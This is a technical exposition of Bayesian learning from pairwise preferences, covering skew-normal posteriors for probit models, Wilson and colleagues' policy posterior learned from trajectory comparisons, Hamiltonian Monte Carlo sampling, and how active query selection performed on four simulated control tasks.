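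The error arises because answers become less informative as the true utility difference grows. At a difference of 2σ, one answer carries about a fifth of the information it would carry on an even pair, and the prior carries as much information as 7.6/s² answers. At 3σ, the prior carries as much as 69/s² answers. The prior therefore has the most influence on large preferences, even though its width is the same throughout.

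### Many parameters

If the engineer scores clips on several features, x and θ become lists of numbers. Suppose the parameters have independent priors and the ratio for feature j is sⱼ = τ|xⱼ|/σ. The variances add, so the ratio for the whole comparison is

s = √(s₁² + s₂² + … + sₚ²).

A hundred features with sⱼ = 0.3 give s = 3. Although the prior on each weight is strong, the engineer is assuming that viewers usually have near-certain preferences between clips.

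Infinite estimates also become more common with many parameters, since the answers need not be unanimous and no pair need appear more than once. Chopin and Ridgway (2015), in *Leave Pima Indians alone*, note that maximum likelihood breaks down under "complete separation", when some setting of the parameters predicts every answer correctly. Scaling those parameters up always improves the fit, so no finite estimate is best. Such a setting always exists when there are no more answers than parameters and the comparisons' feature differences are linearly independent. With a Gaussian prior, the posterior has a single peak at finite parameter values.

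The posterior is still not Gaussian, and for decades statisticians treated it as having no recognizable form. Durante (2018), in *Conjugate Bayes for probit regression via unified skew-normals*, proved that it belongs to a known family. If the prior is Gaussian and each answer has a probit likelihood with a weighted sum of parameters inside Φ, the posterior is a unified skew-normal distribution, whatever the number of answers and parameters. In the terms used here,

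p(θ | D) = (prior density at θ) × Φ(z₁) × … × Φ(zₙ) / P(all n impression differences are positive).

Each impression difference is the winner's impression minus the loser's, so observing the n answers is the same as observing that all n differences are positive. Before any answers, the parameters and the differences have a joint Gaussian distribution. The posterior is the distribution of the parameters given that every difference is positive. Durante's theorem describes it with five quantities.

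| Ingredient | Meaning | Value after one answer, with one parameter |
|---|---|---|
| ξ | Prior mean of each parameter | 0 |
| Ω | Prior variances and covariances of the parameters | τ² |
| Γ | Correlations between the impression differences | 1 |
| Δ | Correlation of each parameter with each impression difference | s/√(1 + s²) |
| γ | Prior mean of each impression difference, divided by its standard deviation | 0 |

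The quantities ξ and Ω keep their prior values however many answers arrive, so they are not the posterior mean and covariance. The answers enter through Γ, Δ and γ. With a zero-mean prior, γ is always zero. If Δ were zero too, the parameters would be independent of the answers, and the posterior would equal the prior.

The theorem also gives the probability of the next answer, which is the probability of all n + 1 answers divided by the probability of the first n. In the one-parameter case with s = 1, ten answers all favour A with probability 1/11 and eleven all do with probability 1/12, which gives the ratio of 11/12 found above. Any weighted sum of the parameters, such as the utility difference between two clips that nobody has compared, also has a unified skew-normal posterior. The prior can itself be unified skew-normal, so the engineer can use today's posterior as the prior for tomorrow's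 answers, and the new posterior will belong to the same family.

Durante and Augusto Fasano later extended the result to choices among more than two options. *Bayesian Conjugacy in Probit, Tobit, Multinomial Probit and Extensions* (Anceschi, Fasano and colleagues, 2022) brought such findings into one framework and added further models, notably tobit regression, in which the analyst sees a measurement's exact value if it is above zero and otherwise learns only that it is not. These models share a Gaussian quantity that the analyst observes fully in some cases and only partly in others.

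### Why the posterior is skewed

If the engineer could read the impression differences as numbers, she would have an ordinary regression problem, and the posterior would be Gaussian. She learns only their signs. Durante makes this visible by writing the posterior as the sum of a Gaussian variable and a weighted combination of truncated ones, which are Gaussian variables restricted to one side of a cut-off. For one parameter and one answer of A, the sum is

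θ = τ × (√(1 − δ²) × V₀ + δ × |V₁|), with δ = s/√(1 + s²),

where V₀ and V₁ are independent standard normal draws. The symmetric part, V₀, is the uncertainty that would remain even if she knew the impression difference exactly. The one-sided part, |V₁|, produces the skew. At s = 0.3 its weight δ is only 0.29, and the posterior looks almost normal. At s = 3 the weight is 0.95, and the posterior is close to half a bell curve.

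Many practical methods replace this shape with a Gaussian. The simplest is the Laplace approximation, which centres the Gaussian on the MAP estimate and matches its width to the curvature there. For ten of ten with τ = 3, the Gaussian has a mean of 2.34 and a standard deviation of 1.17, while the exact posterior has a mean of 3.37 and a standard deviation of 1.62. The chance of a contrary next answer is 6.4 per cent under the Gaussian and 1.8 per cent under the exact posterior. The chance that θ is negative is 2.3 per cent under the Gaussian and about 1 in 20,000 under the exact posterior. For eight of ten under the same prior, the peak (0.82) and the mean (0.86) almost coincide, and the Gaussian introduces much less error. The error is greatest where the answers limit a parameter from one side only.

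Benavoli, Azzimonti and Piga (2020), in *Preferential Bayesian optimisation with Skew Gaussian Processes*, extended Durante's result to pairwise preferences and found the same problem with realistic utilities. They generated seven comparisons between points on a wavy function with its maximum at zero. Near the maximum, the Laplace approximation heavily underestimated the mean utility. When they used each posterior to choose which points to compare next, the exact one soon led to a point very close to the maximum, while the approximation led to the edge of the search range. Averaged over 20 repetitions from different starting comparisons, the exact posterior always did better. Both versions had the same prior and settings, so the difference must come from the approximation.

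Other Gaussian approximations can be centred away from the peak, though they are still symmetric. Expectation propagation adjusts its Gaussian by matching the mean and variance as it processes each answer. Chopin and Ridgway describe a consensus in machine learning that it is more accurate than the Laplace approximation.

Pozza, Durante and Szabo (2024), in *Skew-symmetric approximations of posterior distributions*, instead start with a symmetric approximation and correct it. The method draws a value from the Gaussian and compares the posterior density there with the density at its mirror image about the centre. It then keeps one of the two at random, with probabilities proportional to those densities. In the ten-of-ten example, a draw of 0.34 has its mirror image at 4.34, where the posterior density is about 34 times as high, so the method switches to 4.34 about 97 per cent of the time.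 They prove that this improves the approximation as a whole at any sample size, but some error remains. In this example the mean moves only from 2.34 to about 2.83, roughly halfway to 3.37, because the corrected draws are no further from the centre than the original ones.

### The cost of exactness

The exact formula is hard to compute because its denominator is the probability that n correlated Gaussian variables are all positive. This probability has a simple expression for two variables, which gave the arcsine above, but not for n in general. Programs have to estimate it numerically, and the work grows quickly with n. Sampling from the posterior avoids the denominator but requires draws of n correlated variables that all satisfy their constraints, which also becomes slow as n grows. The number of parameters affects the computing time far less than n does.

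Durante's method therefore suits problems with few answers and many parameters. He puts its practical limit at typically a few hundred observations. To predict which tissues were cancerous, Durante fitted 517 coefficients to gene-expression data from 50 tissue samples. The exact method produced 887 independent draws per second, compared with 13 to 19 for three standard samplers. He gave each coefficient a prior standard deviation of 4, following common advice for a "weakly informative" prior, and scaled the gene measurements to a standard deviation of 0.5. Across 517 coefficients, these choices make s about 46 for a typical tissue, so the prior put about 98 per cent of its probability on chances of cancer below 0.1 or above 0.9.

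The limit is similar for pairwise judgements. In *Fullrank*, Niederman (2025) describes a program that ranks a list from its user's pairwise comparisons and samples from the exact posterior. On his laptop, each draw took a few milliseconds with up to about 100 comparisons and 50 milliseconds with up to about 200. At the slower rate, ten thousand draws take more than eight minutes. With thousands of answers, researchers use approximations, or sampling methods such as Hamiltonian dynamics and Gibbs sampling, which reach the posterior through a long series of dependent steps.

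## Learning a controller from comparisons: the posterior over its parameters

Durante's exact posterior requires the utility difference to be a weighted sum of the parameters, which is rarely true for a controller. If an engineer changes one parameter of a walking robot's controller, the robot may speed up, lean or fall over, and no simple formula relates that parameter to a viewer's judgement of the result. Wilson and colleagues still put the posterior on the policy parameters. They assume that the expert has a hidden "target policy" in mind, and they treat her answers as evidence about its parameters.

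Wilson and colleagues had in mind experts who cannot demonstrate a behaviour, perhaps because the robot has too many joints to move by hand, but who can recognise which of two attempts comes closer to it. Riad Akrour and colleagues had already asked experts to compare a robot's runs in 2011. Wilson and colleagues wanted to ask only about short clips. By their account, the earlier method needed runs long enough to show how often a policy visits each part of the state space, and an expert who knew how well the demonstrated policies would perform.

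### From distances to a posterior

In each query, the expert sees two trajectories that start in the same state and picks the one that looks more like what the target policy would have done.

To turn this into a probability, the model needs a distance between behaviours. At any one time step, a robot is in a state s and takes an action a, both of them lists of numbers. The distance between two such state-action pairs is

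k = ‖s − s′‖ + ‖a − a′‖,

where the bars denote ordinary straight-line (Euclidean) length. Suppose one cart is 0.3 metres ahead of another, moves 0.4 metres per second faster and pushes with one more unit of force. Then k = √(0.3² + 0.4²) + 1 = 1.5. Adding up k over all the time steps gives f(ξ, ξ′), the distance between two whole trajectories ξ and ξ′.

The target policy may choose its actions partly at random, so it need not produce the same run twice. The model therefore takes an average. For a clip ξ and a candidate policy with parameters θ,

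d(ξ, θ) = the expected value of f(ξ, ξ*),

where ξ* is a run of policy θ from the clip's starting state. A policy that tends to behave like the clip has a small d. The latent utility of a clip is −d(ξ, θ), and the probit likelihood for clips A and B is

P(expert picks A | θ) = Φ((d(B, θ) − d(A, θ)) / σ).

The distance to B comes first because a policy that behaves unlike B makes A the more likely answer.

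Wirth, Akrour and colleagues (2017), in *A Survey of Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods*, print this likelihood with the two distances in the opposite order and √2σ in the denominator. The order must be a slip, because they write just before the formula that the likelihood is high when the policy's runs are closer to the preferred trajectory. If the policy's expected distance is 2 from the preferred clip and 3 from the other, and σ = 1, the 2012 formula gives the answer a probability of 0.84 and the survey's gives 0.24. Correcting the order raises 0.24 to 0.76. The remaining gap comes from the √2, which would be correct if σ were the noise on each option.

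Wilson and colleagues complete the model with a zero-mean Gaussian prior whose covariance matrix is diagonal, so the parameters start out independent. The posterior is then

p(θ | D) ∝ exp(−Σⱼ θⱼ²/(2τ²)) × Πᵢ Φ((d(loserᵢ, θ) − d(winnerᵢ, θ)) / σ),

where ∝ means "proportional to" and Π multiplies the terms for all the answers. A good θ is already a working controller, so the engineer needs no further search.

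### One answer and two candidate policies

Suppose the engineer is weighing two candidates, a brisk policy and a cautious one. She simulates each of them many times from the clips' starting state and finds these average distances, with σ = 1. (The numbers are invented.)

| Policy | Distance to clip A | Distance to clip B | Difference | Chance that the expert picks A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brisk | 2.0 | 3.0 | 1.0 | 0.841 |
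| Cautious | 2.8 | 2.3 | −0.5 | 0.309 |

The expert picks A. This answer is 0.841/0.309 = 2.73 times as probable under the brisk policy as under the cautious one, so it multiplies the odds in favour of the brisk policy by that factor.

The posterior odds also depend on the prior. Suppose the brisk policy's squared parameters sum to 6 and the cautious policy's sum to 2. With τ² = 2, the prior odds of brisk to cautious are exp(−(6 − 2)/4) = 0.37. Multiplying by the likelihood ratio of 2.73 gives 1.00, so the expert's answer leaves the two policies almost equally probable. If the expert had picked B, the likelihood ratio would have been 0.159/0.691 = 0.23, and the posterior odds would have been nearly 12 to 1 in favour of the cautious policy.

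### The most that one answer can do

The factor of 2.73 could not have been arbitrarily large, whatever the two policies were. Let D be f(A, B), the distance between the two clips on the screen. Distances of this kind obey the triangle inequality: going from B to a run ξ* by way of A is never shorter than going directly. So

f(B, ξ*) ≤ D + f(A, ξ*).

This holds for every run ξ*, so it also holds on average, and d(B, θ) − d(A, θ) ≤ D. Swapping the clips gives the same limit in the other direction. Every policy, however strange, therefore gives the answer "A" a probability between Φ(−D/σ) and Φ(D/σ), and one answer can change the odds between two policies by at most

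Φ(D/σ) / Φ(−D/σ).

The last column of the table gives the minimum number of answers needed to overturn prior odds of 1,000 to 1.

| Distance between the clips | Largest factor from one answer | Answers needed against 1,000 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5σ | 2.2 | 9 |
| 1σ | 5.3 | 5 |
| 1.645σ | 19 | 3 |
| 2σ | 43 | 2 |
| 3σ | 740 | 2 |

An answer has the full effect only if every run of one policy is closer to clip A than to clip B by the full D, and every run of the other is closer to B by the same amount. This happens, for example, when one policy always reproduces clip A and the other always reproduces clip B. For most pairs of policies the factor is smaller. When choosing what to show, Wilson and colleagues look for two policies whose runs differ by at least 1.645σ on average.

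A linear utility has no such limit. If the utility difference is θ in units of σ, a single answer favours θ = 5 over θ = −5 by about 3.5 million to one. In the policy model, the clips limit how much the expert can convey, and so how much damage a careless answer can do. But the likelihood never reaches zero anywhere, however many answers the expert gives, so a flat prior over all parameter values would give a posterior with an infinite total. The model therefore needs a prior that fades at large parameter values.

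The limit also depends on the length of the clips, because f is a sum over time steps. If two behaviours differ by a steady 0.1σ per step, ten steps give D = σ and a largest factor of 5.3, while thirty steps give D = 3σ and a factor of 740. This assumes that the expert's noise is the same for clips of any length. If every step added an independent error, σ would grow with the square root of the length, and the factor for thirty steps would be only 23.

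### The gradient and its sign

The posterior has no simple closed form, since d is an average over runs that only a simulator can produce. Wilson and colleagues sample from it with a method that needs the gradient, the slope of the log posterior in each parameter. The prior contributes −θⱼ/τ² to the slope for parameter j. An answer contributes

(φ(z)/Φ(z)) × (slope of d(loser, θ) − slope of d(winner, θ)) / σ,

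where z is the quantity inside Φ and φ is the standard normal density. The ratio φ(z)/Φ(z) is 0.06 at z = 2, 0.80 at z = 0 and 2.37 at z = −2, so the answers that θ predicts worst pull on it hardest. (Wilson and colleagues write the density with variance σ², which agrees with this only when σ = 1, the value in their experiments.)

That leaves the slope of d. By definition,

d(ξ, θ) = ∫ f(ξ, ξ*) P(ξ* | θ) dξ*.

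The distance f between two given trajectories does not involve θ. Only the probability of the run does, and the slope of any P equals P times the slope of ln P. Therefore

slope of d(ξ, θ) = ∫ f(ξ, ξ*) P(ξ* | θ) × (slope of ln P(ξ* | θ)) dξ*.

The probability of a run is a product of two kinds of terms, the policy's probabilities of choosing each action and the world's probabilities of moving from each state to the next. The logarithm turns the product into a sum, and the world's terms drop out because they do not depend on θ. What remains is

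slope of d(ξ, θ) = the expected value of f(ξ, ξ*) × Σₜ (slope of ln π(aₜ | sₜ, θ)),

where π(aₜ | sₜ, θ) is the policy's probability of choosing action aₜ in state sₜ. The engineer can estimate this by running the policy N times from the clip's starting state, multiplying each run's distance from the clip by its sum of slopes, and averaging. She never has to differentiate the simulator. If the runs that end up far from the clip are the ones that a larger θ makes more likely, the average is positive, and d rises with θ.

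Wilson and colleagues put a minus sign in front of this expression and keep it in the formula for the estimate. The definition doesn't produce a minus sign, and nothing else in their gradient cancels it. A small example confirms this. Suppose a robot takes a single step, left or right, and its policy steps right with probability p = e^θ/(1 + e^θ). The two possible runs are a distance D apart. The expected distance from the clip in which the robot steps right is (1 − p)D, and its slope in θ is −p(1 − p)D. In the formula, only the leftward run contributes. It has distance D, probability 1 − p and a log-probability slope of −p, so the product is also −p(1 − p)D. With the extra minus sign, the slope would be positive, which would mean that making the robot more likely to step right increases its expected distance from the clip of a robot stepping right.

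The error may exist only in the written text, and even in a program it would be less harmful than it looks because of how the sampler works.

### Hamiltonian Monte Carlo

Wilson and colleagues call their sampler Hybrid Monte Carlo, the name Simon Duane and colleagues gave it in 1987. It is now usually called Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, the name Neal (2011) prefers in *MCMC using Hamiltonian dynamics*. Neal describes it with a frictionless puck sliding over a hilly surface. The puck's position is θ, and the height of the surface is minus the log posterior, so plausible parameters lie in the valleys. Each round of the sampler goes as follows.

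1. Give the puck a random push, by drawing a momentum for each parameter from a Gaussian distribution.
2. Let it slide for L small steps. In each step the program adjusts the momentum by half a step's worth of slope, moves the puck, and adjusts the momentum by another half.
3. Compare the total energy (height plus energy of motion) at the start and the end. If the energy has not risen, accept the new position. If it has risen by an amount h, accept with probability e^(−h), and otherwise count the old position again.

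A real puck's energy would stay constant, but the simulated puck's energy drifts a little because the steps have a finite size. The last stage corrects for this drift. In one of Neal's examples, the energy rises by 0.41 over 25 steps, which gives an acceptance probability of 0.66.

The gradient bends the puck's path, so the puck can travel a long way in one round and still end up somewhere plausible. A simpler sampler would propose random nudges to θ. With many parameters, most large nudges would land somewhere implausible, so it would have to take small steps.

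Neal also points out that the slide may use an approximate surface, as long as the acceptance test uses the right one. A program with the wrong sign in the slope of d would push the puck away from parameters that fit the answers, and the test would reject many proposals. Sampling would be slower, but the accepted draws would still come from the correct posterior.

The engineer has to run the robot's simulator to compute each gradient here, whereas a linear utility needs only a few lines of arithmetic. A slide of L steps takes L + 1 gradient evaluations (*HMC*, 2019). With 50 answers, 100 simulated runs per answer and 20 steps per slide, one proposal would take 21 × 50 × 100 = 105,000 runs, and a thousand proposals would take over a hundred million. Both clips in a query start from the same state, so they can share runs, but the engineer needs new runs whenever θ changes.

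Simulation also introduces error into the acceptance test, since the height of the surface depends on d too. In *Noisy Hamiltonian Monte Carlo for Doubly-Intractable Distributions*, Stoehr, Benson and Friel (2017) replaced both the gradient and the acceptance ratio with simulated estimates, in models of networks and images. Such a sampler no longer draws from exactly the right distribution, though some versions are guaranteed to stay close to it. *Pseudo-Marginal Hamiltonian Monte Carlo* (2016) describes a version that keeps the right distribution, but it needs an estimate of the likelihood that is correct on average. Putting an estimated distance into Φ does not give such an estimate. If the true z is 1 and the simulation error has a standard deviation of 0.5, Φ averages 0.81 instead of 0.84. The error acts like extra noise in the expert's judgement. More runs per answer reduce it but require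 more computation.

The later *Best Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Feedback* (2025) draws approximate samples from the posterior without the chain of slides. It adds random noise to the function whose optimum is the MAP estimate and takes the new optimum as one draw. Repeating this with fresh noise gives more draws.

### Why the posterior can have several peaks

The posterior for a weighted sum of features has a single peak because its logarithm is concave (it never curves upwards). This concavity relies on z being linear in θ, but here z depends on θ through the distance d, which is not linear in θ.

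The limit on one answer's influence makes this failure unavoidable. A concave function defined for all parameter values is either constant or falls without limit in some direction, but ln Φ(z) never falls below ln Φ(−D/σ). An answer's log likelihood therefore cannot be concave unless the answer carries no information about θ. The posterior may still have a single peak, since the prior's contribution is concave and may smooth out any others, but this is no longer guaranteed.

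An example with two peaks is easy to construct. A robot turns by an angle θ, left if θ is positive and right if it is negative, and then drives one metre. To keep things simple, count only its final position in the distance. In clip A the robot ends up one metre behind its starting point, and in clip B one metre ahead. The expert picks A. With distances in metres, σ = 1 and θ in radians,

z = 2|sin(θ/2)| − 2|cos(θ/2)|.

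Driving straight ahead gives z = −2 and a likelihood of 0.023. Turning 180 degrees in either direction gives z = 2 and a likelihood of 0.977. With a prior standard deviation of τ = 2, the posterior has two main peaks, at turns of about 120 degrees to the left and right, where the density is about 20 times its value at zero. The posterior mean is zero, so an engineer who averaged the parameters would send the robot straight ahead, as in the clip the expert rejected. Wilson and colleagues avoid this in their experiments by using the MAP estimate, which they take to be the sampled policy with the highest posterior density.

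They also found signs of several peaks in practice, since the pairs of policies that their query rule selected often came from different ones.

Hamiltonian Monte Carlo has difficulty moving between valleys. In the turning example, only about 1.5 per cent of random pushes are strong enough to carry the puck from the bottom of one valley over the ridge at zero. If the expert gives the same answer ten times, the ridge rises and the chance falls below one in 10¹⁶. More answers therefore make the posterior more informative but harder to explore. Neal writes that the standard method has as much trouble with separated peaks as other samplers that move locally. In his demonstration with two well-separated Gaussian peaks, it stays in one of them for a very long time. When he speeds the puck up during the first half of each slide and slows it down during the second, 11 per cent of slides reach the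 other peak and pass the acceptance test.

The problem is still open. *Sampling the Funnel* (2026) lists it among the method's limitations and notes that most available remedies need either prior knowledge of where the peaks are or a separate training stage. The engineer can start several chains from different places, which may find more peaks but does not show how much probability the region around each peak contains.

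### What the engineer has to supply

The method needs a simulator that can start the robot in any chosen state and run any candidate policy from there. Christiano and colleagues modelled their comparisons closely on these but dropped this requirement, letting clips begin in different states. They note that a robot with dozens of moving parts could not reach randomly chosen states. Letting the starting states differ makes the answers harder to interpret, since a viewer may prefer a clip only because it began in a better state.

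The engineer must also choose a form for the policy. Wilson and colleagues use a softmax policy, which gives each action a score, a weighted sum of state features, and chooses each action with probability proportional to e raised to its score. The weights are the parameters θ. Adding the same amount to a feature's weight for every action changes no probability, so the answers give no information about such a shift and only the prior constrains it. Wirth and colleagues note that choosing a policy form takes knowledge of the task, although good forms exist for many robots and can keep the number of parameters small. A posterior over policy parameters also applies to only one robot in one environment, whereas a utility that scores states and actions can often be reused for another robot or environment.

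The distance is the hardest thing to supply. Wirth and colleagues object that a meaningful distance is hard to define in many tasks, and that Euclidean distance is hard to use in high-dimensional state spaces. If the states are not continuous, as in a board game, it may be unclear what distance means. Abdelkareem, Shehata and Karray (2024), in *Advances in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, repeat the objection and conclude that the method works properly only in low-dimensional continuous spaces.

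High dimensions cause trouble. Suppose the expert cares about one coordinate, in which the target's runs match clip A and differ from clip B by 1. With σ = 1 and no other coordinates, the predicted probability that she picks A is 0.84. Now add a hundred coordinates that she ignores, each typically differing by about 1 between any two runs. The distances become roughly √100 = 10 for A and √101 = 10.05 for B, and the predicted probability falls to 0.52. Chance differences between the clips in the hundred irrelevant coordinates would usually matter more than the difference in the one she cares about.

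Even with few dimensions, the choice of distance can change the result. Measuring an angle in degrees instead of radians makes it count 57 times as much. Two robots with the same gait can be far apart at every time step if one leads with the left foot and the other with the right. A robot that has just lost its balance may be very close, in position and speed, to one that is about to recover.

Wilson and colleagues say that more sophisticated distances could easily replace theirs. The likelihood would keep its form if, for example, an engineer weighted the coordinates or aligned the two gaits before comparing them. But she would then be deciding which features of good walking matter, which is much of the work the comparisons were meant to save her. The limit on one answer's influence would hold only if the new measure satisfied the triangle inequality, which squared distance does not.

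Róbert Busa-Fekete and colleagues compare policies without the distance. As Wirth and colleagues describe it, the expert sees runs from two policies, and the method counts which policy wins more often. Each answer is evidence about only the two policies that produced the runs, so every new policy needs new comparisons. With a distance, one answer is evidence about every policy that the engineer can simulate.

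How much the objection matters depends on whether real experts judge by anything like the chosen distance. Christiano and colleagues doubted that the method would work with real people or on complex tasks, and pointed out that Wilson and colleagues had generated all the expert answers from the model itself.

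## Four simulated control tasks: what the policy posterior learned

Wilson and colleagues tried their method on four simulated control problems in 2012. In their 2017 survey, Wirth and colleagues listed only two approaches to learning a policy directly from preferences. One is the approach used here, which puts a distribution over policy parameters, and the other is to compare and rank whole policies.

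All four problems were standard exercises for learning programs but are easy by later standards. When Christiano and colleagues trained simulated robots with dozens of moving parts, they included a cart-and-pole task only to represent the difficulty of earlier work. By 2017, according to Wirth and colleagues, typical methods needed 5 to 40 preferences to find an optimal policy in problems of this kind, though the set-ups varied too much for most published numbers to be comparable. The 2012 question counts are therefore poor benchmarks, and are more useful for seeing why some comparisons taught the learner much more than others.

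### The tasks and the automated expert

| Task | Goal | Policy parameters | Steps per clip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acrobot | Swing a two-link robot up into a handstand | 12 | 10 |
| Mountain Car | Get a weak car out of a valley by using the slopes to gain speed | 16 | 10 |
| Cart Pole | Keep a pole upright on a moving cart | 12 | 10 or 20 |
| Bicycle Balancing | Keep a bicycle upright for 30,000 steps | 100 | 300 |

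The paper gives two clip lengths for Cart Pole, 10 steps in the text and 20 in the results caption. The bicycle's 300 steps cover only a few seconds of riding because its simulator uses short time steps.

Every policy was a softmax with one weight for each feature-action pair. Mountain Car has eight features, built from the car's position and speed, and two actions, which gives 16 weights. The bicycle task has 20 features and five actions, which gives 100. Only the differences between the actions' weights affect behaviour, so the answers could inform the learner about at most 8 independent combinations of weights in Mountain Car and 80 in the bicycle task.

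For all four tasks, Wilson and colleagues used a noise variance of 1 (σ = 1), a prior mean of 0 and a prior variance of 2 (τ ≈ 1.41). The expert was a program with a target policy that the researchers had designed by hand to be nearly optimal. It sampled its answers using the probabilities from the probit likelihood. The learner received no rewards, but to measure progress, the researchers took the MAP policy from their posterior samples and estimated its average reward in the task.

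### Three ways to choose a question

The researchers supplied a distribution of plausible starting states for the questions, and compared three ways of choosing the two runs.

The simplest, Random, draws two policies from the prior and runs them. It ignores everything the expert has said so far.

Query by Disagreement draws a starting state and two policies from the current posterior, and estimates the average distance between their runs. If the distance exceeds 1.645σ, the program shows the expert one run of each policy. Otherwise it tries another starting state, and after a fixed number of failures it uses the pair that differed most. If two clips were exactly 1.645σ apart and the target policy always reproduced one of them, the expert would pick that clip 95 per cent of the time. The idea comes from "query by committee", in which a program asks for an example's label when two classifiers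 drawn from the posterior disagree about it.

This distance also counts the policies' own randomness as disagreement. Suppose a policy pushes left (−1) or right (+1) by coin toss. Two ten-step runs of the same policy differ in five actions on average, which puts them at least 10 apart, far over the threshold, so the program could count them as a disagreement.

Expected Belief Change starts from a set of candidate questions, again made with policies from the posterior, and picks the one whose answer should move the posterior most. Wilson and colleagues measure the movement by the total absolute difference between the old and new densities,

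∫ |p(θ | D) − p(θ | D, answer)| dθ,

averaged over the two possible answers. The formula looks forbidding, but it simplifies. Let q(θ) be the probability that the expert picks A if θ is the target, and let q̄ be the average of q(θ) over the posterior. An answer of A multiplies the density at θ by q(θ)/q̄, and an answer of B multiplies it by (1 − q(θ))/(1 − q̄). Weighting the two changes by the answers' probabilities, q̄ and 1 − q̄, cancels the denominators and leaves

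expected change = 2 × posterior average of |q(θ) − q̄|.

The method chooses the question on which plausible policies disagree most about the expert's answer. If half of them give A a probability of 0.9 and the other half give it 0.1, the expected change is 0.8. If all of them give A a probability of 0.5, the answer is just as hard to predict, but the expected change is zero because the answer would reveal only the expert's noise.

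Wilson and colleagues kept the longer form, which contains a ratio of two normalizing constants, and estimated that ratio with fresh draws from the prior. These draws were unnecessary, because for an answer of A the ratio is 1/q̄, and they had already estimated q̄ from the posterior draws.

### What the learner achieved

The learner reached the target policy's performance in all four tasks, whichever way it chose its questions. Wilson and colleagues took the success of even the Random strategy as evidence that their posterior sampling was effective.

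The number of questions varied much more. In Mountain Car, Random needed more than 500 questions to match Expected Belief Change with 50. Active selection also helped greatly in Cart Pole. In Acrobot, Random found the target after about 25 questions, which left little room for improvement. The three curves were hard to tell apart for the bicycle. Expected Belief Change was slightly better than Query by Disagreement on every task except the bicycle.

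These results are averages over repeated learning runs, 20 according to the text but 50 according to the caption. With 20 runs, the standard error of each average would be about 1.6 times as large as with 50. That hardly matters for a tenfold difference, but it does matter for the slight advantage of one active method over the other.

Expected Belief Change also took about ten times as much computation as Query by Disagreement. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how long the expert has to wait. Christiano and colleagues' contractors needed three to five seconds per comparison. At four seconds each, 500 questions take about 33 minutes and 50 take a little over three. Asking only 50 therefore saves half an hour, or 36 seconds per question asked. If the computer takes longer than that to choose each question, an expert who waits for it finishes no sooner.

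### Plateaus

Wilson and colleagues looked at the clips from Mountain Car and Cart Pole and found that Random tended to show pairs that were hard to distinguish, and that its later questions resembled its earlier ones. They attributed this to "plateaus" in policy space, regions where different parameters produce nearly identical behaviour.

A softmax policy shows how a plateau can form. If one action's score leads the other's by 5, the policy chooses it with probability 0.993. Doubling every weight raises the lead to 10 and the probability to 0.99995. The parameters are twice as far from zero, but if each policy's lead stays constant over a ten-step clip, a pair of clips, one from each policy, will both contain only the favoured action about 93 per cent of the time.

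Questions about such pairs are nearly worthless. Consider two candidate policies, each of which always reproduces one of the two clips, and suppose one of them is the target. If the clips are D apart, each answer adds on average

(Φ(D/σ) − Φ(−D/σ)) × ln(Φ(D/σ)/Φ(−D/σ))

to the log odds in favour of the true one.

| Distance between the clips | Chance that the expert picks the right clip | Average gain in log odds | Answers needed to match one at 1.645σ |
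|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1σ | 0.54 | 0.013 | 208 |
| 0.5σ | 0.69 | 0.31 | 9 |
| 1.645σ | 0.95 | 2.65 | 1 |

In this idealized calculation, if random pairs were about half a σ apart, they would require nearly ten times as many questions as pairs at the threshold. The repetition the researchers noticed would have slowed Random further.

Plateaus also make learning easier in one way. Twenty-five yes-or-no answers carry at most 25 bits of information, or about two for each of Acrobot's 12 parameters, and the expert's noise reduces that. This is far too little to determine the parameters precisely. But the learner's score depended only on behaviour, so the MAP policy could be anywhere in the region that behaves like the target. "Learning the target policy" here means matching its performance, and the learned parameters may have been quite different from the target's.

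### Why the bicycle was easy for Random

The bicycle did not have the greatest need for carefully chosen questions, even though it has by far the most parameters. Wilson and colleagues attribute this to the clips' length and starting states. From most configurations the bicycle goes out of control whatever the rider does, so all policies look alike. The researchers therefore started every clip close to balance, where a poor policy is soon recognisable and better policies are common enough for random draws to include them.

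The noise setting probably helped too, since σ stayed at 1 however long the clip was. Two behaviours that differ by a steady 0.01 per step are 0.1σ apart after ten steps and 3σ apart after 300, so the chance of a correct answer rises from 0.54 to 0.999. The automated expert may have made very few mistakes on the bicycle task for this reason alone. A person is unlikely to become that much more reliable when watching a clip thirty times as long.

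The choice of starting states is prior knowledge that doesn't appear in the Gaussian prior. Akrour, Schoenauer and colleagues (2014), in *Programming by Feedback*, objected that this choice requires considerable expertise about the problem, and noted that the method assumes people can judge fragments of behaviour. They conceded that the long demonstrations in their own earlier method made ranking errors more likely.

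### Better questions, or just better policies?

Both active methods differ from Random in two ways, since they draw policies from the posterior instead of the prior and then select among the resulting questions. A fourth method that drew two policies from the posterior and showed their runs without selecting among questions would have separated the two effects. Without it, the tenfold saving in Mountain Car could come largely from showing policies that already fit the expert's answers.

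Later results are at least compatible with that. For example, *Active Query Synthesis for Preference Learning* (2026) reports tuning the gains of a unicycle robot's controller, which set how strongly it corrects its course. The random method again ignored the answers, choosing gains from anywhere in the parameter space, and both active methods consistently beat it.

The advantage is less dependable when the random questions are drawn from the learner's current behaviour. Christiano and colleagues trained several models of the viewer's preferences and picked the pairs of clips from their current policy on which the models' predictions varied most. This method is close to Expected Belief Change, with a variance in place of an absolute difference. In some tasks it made the results worse. Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Random Is Hard to Beat*, trained language models of up to 7 billion parameters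 on pairs of their own answers, with other models as judges. An active selection rule took about 20 times as long per round as random choice and brought negligible gains in how often the judges preferred the trained model. It did stop one model, Gemma-2B, from losing much of its general ability in some runs.

These studies differ in more than the source of their random questions. The language models were already capable before training began, which Oh and colleagues consider another reason why selection added so little. Their selection rule also favoured pairs with a large predicted difference over pairs whose outcome was in doubt. On this evidence, the posterior draws are a plausible source of the 2012 savings, but only a test of the missing fourth method could settle the question.

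### An expert built from the model

The experiments used an automated expert instead of people, and it shared the learner's distance and noise model, so the likelihood was correct by construction. The results show that the sampler and the query methods can recover a good policy under those conditions. They do not show that human judgements follow the model, or that the learner would still learn a good policy from an expert who, for example, ignored the handlebars and watched only the bicycle's lean.

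The researchers also did not score the posterior as a distribution. They used its spread to choose questions, but judged the outcome by a single policy, the MAP estimate. A posterior can have a good peak and still be far too narrow or too wide. They could have checked whether the target's average reward fell within the central 90 per cent of the rewards earned by policies drawn from the posterior. An engineer deciding whether to stop asking questions would need this kind of information, since the MAP policy cannot be scored when there is no reward to measure.

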